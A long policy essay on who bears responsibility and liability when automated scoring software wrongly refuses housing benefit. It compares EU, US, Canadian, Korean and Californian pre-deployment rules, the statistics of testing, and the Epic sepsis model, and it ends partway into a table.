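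The arrangement has weaknesses. A programme head with a backlog of applications has a reason to sign, and the reviewer works for the same agency. The Chief AI Officer has to both promote and police AI adoption. A low-ranking official may know the applicants best but find it hard to refuse a system the deputy secretary wants. The memorandum sets no penalty for accepting a bad risk, so any consequences for the signer would have to come from ordinary personnel rules or outside scrutiny.

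### Liability law in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even without proof that they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* count software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or as an online service.

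Germany's new product liability rules cover apps, software and AI systems from the deadline (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria legislates, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company.

The change matters a lot for a medical device but little for housing benefit, because the Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The recitals to *Directive (EU) 2024 of the European Parliament and the Council on liability* exclude "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" as grounds for liability on their own.

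A refused benefit is an economic loss, which the Directive does not cover on its own. The applicant could claim against the software company only if the refusal also led to harm that it does cover, such as a medically recognised psychological injury after an eviction. She would then have to prove that a defect in the software caused the injury. The Directive eases that burden of proof where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet, as EUbusiness notes, but only for people whose harm it covers.

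A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, would have covered more kinds of loss. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The applicant would still have had to establish that fault and rely on a national law that compensates for financial loss.

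The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act relies mainly on regulators and fines and gives no general right to compensation, so for someone with rent arrears it is a weak substitute for a liability law.

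She could also appeal, which might get her the benefit she should have had. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. It might apply here if the caseworker's step was a formality and no exception allowed an automated decision. National law on the liability of public bodies may cover further losses, but it varies and often requires more than a simple mistake.

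### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. Software adds more contributors, including programmers who never meet the people their code affects.

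In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, in which the nearest human is blamed for a system they had little control over. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", protecting the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had signaled a relief valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame still went to the operators who misread the situation.

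To test both ideas on the housing claim, suppose the company found in its own tests that the software wrongly refused 4 percent of eligible applicants overall but 15 percent of those with irregular earnings. The company gave the agency only the 4 percent figure. The agency's reviewer noticed the gap in the evidence, the programme head signed anyway, and the caseworker had six minutes for the file. These figures are invented. The table assumes an EU country whose agencies have adopted a US-style signature.

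| | What they knew | What they could have done | What they would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | The 15 percent figure | Fix the projection or warn the agency | Nothing to the applicant under product liability law; perhaps something to the agency under their contract |
| Agency | The 4 percent figure and the reviewer's comment | Test the system on people with irregular earnings, or process them without a score | The benefit owed, and possibly damages |
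| Programme head | The reviewer's comment | Refuse to sign until someone ran the test | Nothing |
| Caseworker | The score and the file | Check all twelve payslips and override the recommendation | Nothing to the applicant, but perhaps a disciplinary penalty |

This is a problem of many hands, because the caseworker decided the application without the crucial number, which was held by a company with no say in the decision. The caseworker could also easily become a crumple zone, since the refusal carries his name, the payslips were in the file, and he had the formal power to override. An internal investigation could end with the correct finding that he failed to follow procedure, though the programme head's signature makes it harder to stop there.

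One objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest human is sometimes really at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention, as well as Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

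She seems to have done something wrong, but she alone received a criminal penalty for a failure that investigators had traced to both. The caseworker's situation seems similar. He may deserve some criticism for not opening the payslips, but much less if opening them on every file would have taken twice the time he had.

### Whether the provider or the deployer should pay

The case for strict provider liability treats AI like ordinary consumer goods. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The manufacturer has to pay for the damage, and nobody defends the charger as innovative. Applying this to benefit decisions would mean extending no-fault liability to financial loss. An applicant wouldn't need to prove that the provider was careless with a model she can't inspect. The provider can also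 correct a flaw for every agency that uses the software and spread the cost of claims across its customers.

But a scoring system is less self-contained than a charger, because its errors depend partly on the agency's data and on the score at which the agency refuses people. Caseworkers also make mistakes without the software. Suppose they would wrongly refuse 500 people a year without it and 300 with it. A company that had to pay for all 300 would face a large bill even though its product had reduced wrongful refusals by 200.

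Supporters can reply that strict liability covers only defects, such as projecting a year's income from one month when the company could have used an average. This seems a good answer, but the applicant would then need an expert to show the design was defective, which would make strict liability less simple.

The case for making the deploying agency liable is that it chose the software, set the cut-off and issued the refusal. The applicant already knows which agency that is, and a public body is unlikely to go bankrupt. An agency that expects to pay for wrongful refusals also has a reason to test the software before buying it and to give caseworkers enough time.

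Critics answer that the agency may be paying for a flaw it could not have found, with money that might otherwise have gone to benefits. They add that the company has little reason to fix the product. In the US, sovereign immunity also blocks many damages claims against government bodies, so legislators would have to waive it first.

A combination would suit housing benefit better than either rule alone. The applicant would claim from the agency, and the agency would recover the money from the company if the design was at fault. The applicant would need to show only that the refusal was wrong and what she lost as a result. The agency and the company would argue about the cause, since they hold the test results and the logs.

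This works only if the agency can recover the money. Suppose the contract caps the company's liability at one year's licence fee of €200,000, and the flaw costs 1,000 applicants €3,000 each. The agency would owe €3 million and recover at most a fifteenth of that. A law could forbid such caps, much as Colorado voids indemnities in discrimination cases. Otherwise the agency has to negotiate the cap before it buys the software, when it knows least about how often the software is wrong.

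## What must be shown before deployment

An agency could negotiate a better contract if it knew the software's error rate before signing. Most frameworks require some evidence before launch, but they differ in who must accept it. The table ranks their requirements from weakest to strongest.

| Requirement | Who has to agree before launch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Nobody | Colorado's duty on developers to pass on known limitations |
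| Documents kept for inspection | A manager in the business; a regulator can ask for the file later | California's risk assessments |
| Self-assessment | The provider, which declares that it meets detailed legal requirements | EU rules for most Annex III systems |
| Independent review | An official, who first gets comments from someone who did not build the system | M-25-21 and, for riskier systems, Canada's directive |
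| Outside approval | A body that can say no | Medical devices, and some biometric systems in the EU |

The ranking is based on who checks the evidence. An EU provider's self-assessment therefore ranks below M-25-21's independent review, even though it requires far more technical paperwork. Disclosure ranks last partly because it requires no new evidence. For example, a Colorado developer that never tested its software on people with irregular earnings has nothing to report about them.

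### Testing under M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". They must also identify the expected benefits and prepare plans to reduce the risks. Its memorandum sets no pass mark, so a federal agency running the housing scheme would decide for itself what error rate to accept.

Both methods the memorandum suggests for testing a product without access to its code would work here. Officials could query the software with pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one applicant earned much more than usual last month. Both applicants would still be under the annual income limit, so if the software approves one and refuses the other, the agency has found the projection error.

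The agency could also give the company real cases. Suppose it takes 2,000 old applications, has senior caseworkers carefully decide each one again, and sends the company the files without those decisions. The caseworkers found 1,500 of the applicants eligible, and the software recommends refusing 60 of them, an error rate of 4 percent. But 30 of the 60 errors involve the 200 eligible applicants with irregular earnings. The error rate for that group is 15 percent, against about 2 percent for the other eligible applicants.

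The agency should keep the test answers to itself, since a company that had them could tune its software to match them. The memorandum separately encourages agencies to make sure vendors don't train on the test data.

### The seven-part impact assessment

The agency must also complete an impact assessment before deployment. It has seven parts:

- the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, such as a fall in the average wait from 60 days to 20
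- the quality of the data and their fitness for the purpose, including any information about legally protected groups
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with plans to reduce the harms
- a schedule for reassessment, and procedures for retesting after significant changes
- the costs and any expected savings
- the independent reviewer's findings
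- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The data part should prompt someone to ask how accurate the agency's old decisions were, because the company trained the software on them. If caseworkers used to refuse people with irregular earnings too readily, the software has probably learned to do the same.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government-wide AI guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts identified. GAO wants more direction on several topics, including how to cover AI-specific risks in privacy impact assessments. Such direction would be useful for software that matches applicants to tax and payroll records.

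The rule that the independent reviewer must have had no part in development is easy to meet for purchased software. Nobody at the agency developed the product, so on a literal reading even the manager who chose it could review it. The chief AI officer sets up the review process and could require a more independent reviewer. The reviewer has to identify concerns and gaps but doesn't have to repeat any tests and cannot block the launch. The memorandum also doesn't require the agency to publish the assessment.

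The exemption for pilots has four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum sets no numerical limits. The agency must centrally track the chief AI officer's certification. People must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption for pilots makes sense because an agency can't easily gather real-world evidence without some real-world use. But a real applicant can still be refused during a pilot, so a careful agency would have a caseworker decide every pilot claim again before sending the decision letter.

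### What an EU provider has to prove

In the EU, the company must supply most of the evidence. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for a high-risk system, and Article 9, on risk management, applies throughout the system's life. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) breaks risk management into steps: describe the system, identify its risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), reduce them through design, controls, information and training, and test the result. The company chooses its own metrics and thresholds, but it must define them before testing so that it can't set a pass mark after seeing the scores.

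Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A company building a system for a benefit that gig workers often claim would struggle to meet this requirement with training data from ten thousand salaried applicants and forty gig workers.

To check for bias, the company may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU law normally protects tightly. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 let deployers as well as providers use such data this way, under strict safeguards and only where nothing else would work. The housing agency could check whether the software wrongly refuses disabled applicants more often than others, but the amendments do not require it to.

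Articles 11 to 13 require technical documentation, automatic logs, and instructions for the deployer. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. A company would probably break this rule if it knew about the 15 percent error rate for irregular earners but gave the agency only the 4 percent average. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

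Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, as well as robustness and cybersecurity. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops. The housing software could easily create such a loop. If it wrongly refuses irregular earners, caseworkers accept the refusals, and the company then retrains it on those decisions, the error will appear in the training data as correct practice.

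### Internal control or a notified body

The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires internal control, with no outside body, for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every category on the list except biometrics. The housing software falls under point 5, so the company does its own assessment.

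Under internal control, the company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the software complies, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and keeps the documents for ten years. A regulator may ask for the documents at any time but doesn't have to review them before the first sale.

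Only biometric systems, such as face recognition and emotion recognition, can require review by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documentation, can ask for more tests or run its own, and can refuse a certificate. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

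Even a biometrics company can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the Act. The EU may therefore require an outside check on software that recognises faces in crowds, but it does not require one for software whose use can affect whether a family can pay its rent. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law.

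The EU AI Act allows a derogation from the conformity assessment in exceptional cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025). The grounds include public security and the protection of life and health. A backlog of benefit claims would be unlikely to qualify.

The EU also has stricter conditions than M-25-21 for testing a system on real people. A provider can test an Annex III system in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with a prospective deployer. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, although silence for 30 days can count as approval. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the agency must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. An applicant who needs help with next month's rent may not feel free to refuse,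 so the agency would have to make it very clear that refusing would not affect her claim.

### Most of the standards are missing

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that each published standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption.

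The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the final vote, and any comments are left for the next version.

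One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records it as in force from 14 October 2026. The others were still in development that month. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for consultation in July, and those on bias and data quality were due to follow in September.

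The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, adds a complaint about how the standards are being developed. Outsiders have reason to care because a standard on data quality could determine in practice how many irregular earners a "representative" data set needs.

For the housing company, the delay doesn't change the procedure, because internal control applies with or without standards. But EN 18286 covers how the company runs its quality checks, not how accurate the software must be, so the company still has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means. The delay does change the procedure for a biometrics company, which can't choose internal control without a full set of standards to apply and has to go to a notified body.

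### The agency's own assessment and registration

Article 27 separately requires the agency to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* lists companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance as also covered.

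The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes housing among the public services that private entities may provide. A housing association that allocates social homes would therefore probably have to do the assessment, while an ordinary landlord probably would not.

The assessment has six parts: how the agency will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency must base the risk part on what the company told it. If the company's instructions leave out the error rate for irregular earners, the assessment may leave it out too, unless the agency runs its own tests.

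The 2026 amendments reduce the paperwork. The EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire, perhaps as an automated tool, and the agency can refer to or copy parts of its data protection impact assessment. But the two documents have different subjects. A data protection assessment may cover access to the payroll records in detail without saying much about the harm to a family that loses its home.

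The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but doesn't have to wait for approval. As a public authority, the agency also registers its own use of the system in the EU database, with a summary of its findings. An applicant can look up that entry, but not the full assessment.

It may be some time before any of this evidence exists. Software on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly, though Orrick notes a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Every later copy of a model is dated from the first sale. An agency that handles 10,000 applications a year could process more than 26,000 with unassessed software between December 2027 and August 2030.

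### Canada, South Korea and California

Canada's directive uses outside experts more than M-25-21 does. At impact levels II and III, a department must have at least one qualified expert review the system. The expert may come from government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. Level IV requires two experts. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

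The department must publish the impact assessment and either the review or a plain-language summary of it before the system goes into production. It must also test the data for unintended bias. Like the American reviewer, the Canadian expert can't veto the launch. But a department that ignored a warning about irregular earners would do so publicly, and a journalist or a tenants' group could question the decision.

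South Korea has a weaker duty. As Cooley notes, operators of high-impact AI need only "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights before building the AI into a product or service. A regulator would probably struggle to prove that a company had not made an effort. But the statute also requires public bodies to give priority to products that have been assessed, so a company that wanted to sell to a housing agency, for example, would have a commercial reason to do an assessment.

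In California, a private landlord must write a risk assessment before using software for significant decisions about tenants. The assessment must describe the purpose, the personal data, the tool's logic, the benefits, the harms to people's privacy and the safeguards. Someone with a say in whether the project goes ahead must review and approve it. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the landlord decides whether they do. The landlord must review the assessment at least every three years and give the regulator the full document within 30 days of a request.

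### Medical AI, where outsiders do approve

Medical devices have the oldest system of prior approval that applies to AI, dating from 1976 in the US. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes. A company can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices take this route, often without a new clinical trial. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, normally with clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

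IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2018, shows how demanding the requirements before deployment can be. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's review. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, the researchers set targets of detecting more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 82.5 percent of those without it. The software achieved 87.2 and 90.7 percent, and the FDA judged the results. None of the frameworks for benefit decisions requires both that targets be set in advance and that someone other than the seller judge the results.

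Approval works best for a product that stays the same, but AI products often change. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by writing the predetermined change control plan into law. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the method it will use to develop and test each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, it might propose to retrain the software for a new camera and release the update only if it still detects at least 85 percent of cases in a reserved set of images. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make that change without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

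In the EU, a notified body assesses most diagnostic software under the medical device rules. The amended AI Act adds its own requirements to the same assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate procedure. Under certain conditions, bodies that already assess medical devices can also assess the AI requirements, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which is often a private company.

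The AI Act's version of the change plan is its exception for changes that the provider planned at the conformity assessment. The FDA would examine a medical device's change plan before accepting it, but nobody outside the housing company would have to examine the company's plan for yearly retraining.

### The file the housing agency would need

The table lists the main documents under each regime. As before, the US and Canadian rows are for a federal scheme (at level III in Canada), the California row is for a private landlord, and the Colorado and South Korean duties may not apply to the agency.

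| Regime | Main documents before launch | Who outside the organisation sees them |
|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Test results; risk mitigation plan; seven-part assessment with the reviewer's comments and a signature | The Office of Management and Budget, if it asks |
| EU AI Act | From the company: declaration of conformity, instructions with accuracy figures, database entry. From the agency: fundamental rights and data protection assessments, registration of use | The market surveillance authority gets the results of the rights assessment; the public gets a summary |
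| Canada's directive | Impact assessment; expert review; bias tests; gender-based analysis | The public, for the impact assessment and at least a summary of the review |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | User protection plan; records of safety measures; explanation of the main criteria; an impact assessment, if efforts produce one | The ministry, if it investigates |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The developer's documentation; notices for applicants | Applicants see the notices |
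| California's rules | Risk assessment with a named approver; notices for tenants | Tenants see the notices; the regulator gets a summary later, and the full assessment if it asks |

A single good test could supply much of this evidence. If the agency had test results for 2,000 old applications, with separate figures for irregular earners, it could use them in the American assessment, the European risk section and the Canadian expert's review.

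### Whether to insist on evidence beforehand

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until tests showed them to be safe and effective. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) for generally letting people try new technologies and dealing with problems as they appear, unless somebody can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

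One of the three premises for requiring evidence before deployment is that some harms are hard to reverse. A tenant who wins her appeal after an eviction receives compensation but probably doesn't get her flat back, so finding the system's error after launch is a poor substitute for finding it before.

Delaying deployment also does harm. Suppose the software would cut the average wait from 60 days to 20, and testing postpones the launch by three months. If the agency receives 10,000 applications a year, 2,500 people would wait 40 days longer. If three-quarters of them are eligible and the software wrongly refuses 4 percent of the eligible applicants, launching immediately would produce 75 wrongful refusals, some of which caseworkers would have made anyway.

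A wrongful refusal stands unless the applicant appeals, while a wait ends without her doing anything, so one wrongful refusal is usually much worse than one long wait. But it isn't obvious that 75 wrongful refusals are worse than 2,500 long waits, and some people will fall into arrears while they wait. M-25-21 sensibly requires agencies to consider the effects of not using AI. The comparison favors a test that takes weeks over one that takes a year. It is a weak reason to skip the test, since running 2,000 old files through the software need not take long.

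The next premise is that victims can't see the cause. The applicant knows that the agency refused her, but not that the software multiplied her income from one good month by twelve. She may assume that she misunderstood the rules. If few people in her position appeal, complaints won't reveal the pattern.

The agency can look for the pattern itself once the system is running, and it should. This premise therefore shows that somebody has to check, but not that the check has to happen before launch. The timing depends on how much damage the software could do while the agency collects enough cases to notice the pattern.

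The remaining premise is that sellers know more than buyers. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars may stop selling. Similarly, a housing agency that can't measure the accuracy of software will tend to choose it on price, which gives companies little reason to spend money on accuracy.

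A national agency can probably demand test results in its contract, which is the free-market alternative to requiring them by law, but a small town has less bargaining power and perhaps nobody who can interpret the results. If 200 towns each spent €20,000 testing the same product, they would spend €4 million in total, while one thorough assessment by the company might cost €300,000.

That saving is a reason to put the main duty on the provider, as the EU does. But a seller's own assessment alone doesn't solve Akerlof's problem, because the buyer still has to trust the seller. It helps only if false statements are risky for the seller, for instance because a regulator checks some of the files and fines companies that misreport their results.

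Cost also affects who can compete. The €300,000 assessment adds €3,000 per customer for a company with 100 customers and €100,000 for one with three. Strict rules could leave the market to a few large firms, which might then raise prices or neglect the product. The EU's simplified forms help small companies with the paperwork but don't make the test much cheaper. Public money for shared test data would probably help more, since every housing company could use the same set of carefully decided cases.

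The hardest objection to answer is that people learn some things only through use. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can foresee a technology's effects well while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are clear, it has become hard to change. No test covers everything. Testing a system on old applications, for example, can't show what will happen when rents jump or a new kind of gig work appears.

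This is a good reason not to demand complete proof before launch, but it doesn't justify launching without any evidence. For a few months, the agency could have the software score live applications while caseworkers decide them as usual, without seeing the scores. The agency would learn how the software handles current applicants without affecting anyone's claim.

A silent run can't show how caseworkers behave once they see a recommendation to refuse next to the file. The agency could test this by showing the scores to a few caseworkers and having a colleague who hasn't seen the score re-decide each case they refuse before the letter goes out.

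## How much that evidence can prove

A test result describes how one version of a system performed on one set of cases in one setting. The housing agency's test on 2,000 old applications found that the software wrongly refused 4 percent of eligible applicants. An official who relies on that figure for next year's version, or for another town, has to assume that the differences don't matter.

A test is valid if it measures what people care about. The agency counted an error whenever the software disagreed with its senior caseworkers, so the error rate is only as reliable as their decisions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, calls a benchmark result incomplete if it lacks figures on how consistently the graders agree. If two senior caseworkers, working separately, would disagree on 5 percent of the files, a 4 percent error rate may reflect their inconsistency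 as much as the software's performance.

Test cases are representative if the people in them resemble the people on whom the agency will use the system. For example, files from a city-centre office may include almost no seasonal farm workers.

Even a representative test goes out of date. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes population shift, where the people change, from acquisition shift, where the instruments that collect the data change. A factory closure that pushes hundreds of people into gig work would be a population shift for the housing agency. A switch from monthly to weekly pay in the payroll records would be an acquisition shift, and software that still expected monthly figures would badly understate everyone's income.

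### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and testers run n independent cases without a failure. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is about e^(−pn). The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

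To show a failure rate below 0.1 percent, the agency therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the agency needs about 4,700 cases in total. Software that only just meets the standard will rarely pass, because with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. At a true rate of 0.01 percent, the chance is about 74 percent.

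Small groups require much larger random samples. If a group makes up 2 percent of applicants, a random sample needs about 150,000 cases to include 3,000 from that group.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Random sample needed for a 2 percent group | Years of applications, at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,500,000 | 150 |

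Targeted sampling avoids most of this work. The agency could pick 3,000 files from the group directly, perhaps by pooling records with other agencies, and ignore the other 147,000. But the result would apply only to that group, and it could still hide a problem in a smaller group, such as disabled gig workers. If the files go back fifteen years, many will describe a labour market that no longer exists. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 slightly edited copies of ten applications would not count as 3,000 cases.

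Targeting also requires knowing who belongs to the group. In *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, 24 percent of the records lacked the person's gender and 14.5 percent lacked the country of origin. The rules under New York City's bias-audit law also let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025).

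Showing that software is bad takes far fewer cases than showing that it is good. In the agency's test, the software wrongly refused 30 of the 200 eligible irregular earners. The 95 percent interval around that rate runs from about 11 to 21 percent, which is more than enough to justify a delay. If it had refused none of the 200, the agency could have concluded only that the true rate was probably below 1.5 percent.

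### A proposal to certify failure rates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate based on statistical tests. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would then test the system, without needing access to the model's internals, and would get the certificate only if the upper bound on the system's failure rate was within the limit. These steps are separate because engineers can measure a failure rate, but how much failure to accept is a public decision.

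The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those confidences follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA calculates how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs that the model classifies correctly, averages the results and adds an error margin.

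The experimental evidence comes from earlier work on RoMA. Researchers compared it with an exact method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for exact calculation. RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values and took less than 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and it timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems. In a test of language models with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 percent, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84 percent. However, such data often fail the check for a normal distribution, and then the formal guarantee does not hold.

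Levy and Perl also work through an automatic braking system but report no measured failure rate. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours and note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance: n = ln(1/α) / 2t², where t is the error margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which nobody could collect. Even a limit of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence requires about 1.5 million cases by this formula, compared with 3,000 by the rule of three. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative.

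For housing benefit, a more basic problem is that software could be very robust and still be wrong about irregular earners. gRoMA starts from cases the model gets right and checks whether small changes would make it fail. But software that multiplies one month's pay by twelve makes the same mistake every time, and changing the payslip by a few euros wouldn't alter the refusal. The proposal doesn't claim to cover fairness or inputs outside the certified range.

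Levy and Perl also claim that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. That seems right for general AI rules. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and M-25-21 sets no minimum score for passing.

Some sectoral rules do set measurable thresholds. Aviation has a one-in-a-billion limit for critical functions such as flight control, as Levy and Perl explain. The FDA judged the eye-disease software IDx-DR against numerical targets, though those applied only to that product. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, under which investigators may look into a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. That rule sets a measurable threshold for scrutiny, though not quite a definition of acceptable risk.

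Even with a numerical threshold, someone must choose what to count. Researchers at pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments, had pooled applications across jobs and employers and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined the company's deployed decisions across multiple employers and found adverse impact by race. Pooling can hide such differences. If one employer selects 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.7. If another employer with the same numbers of white and Black applicants has the reverse rates, the pooled rates are equal.

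### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical-records company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

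In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital system. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent) while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations.

The main problem was validity. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. A larger test with the same definition would have made the results more precise without correcting this error.

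Performance also varied by setting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

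Those results are for a version that many hospitals have since replaced. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the results were broadly consistent with Epic's own figures.

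| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
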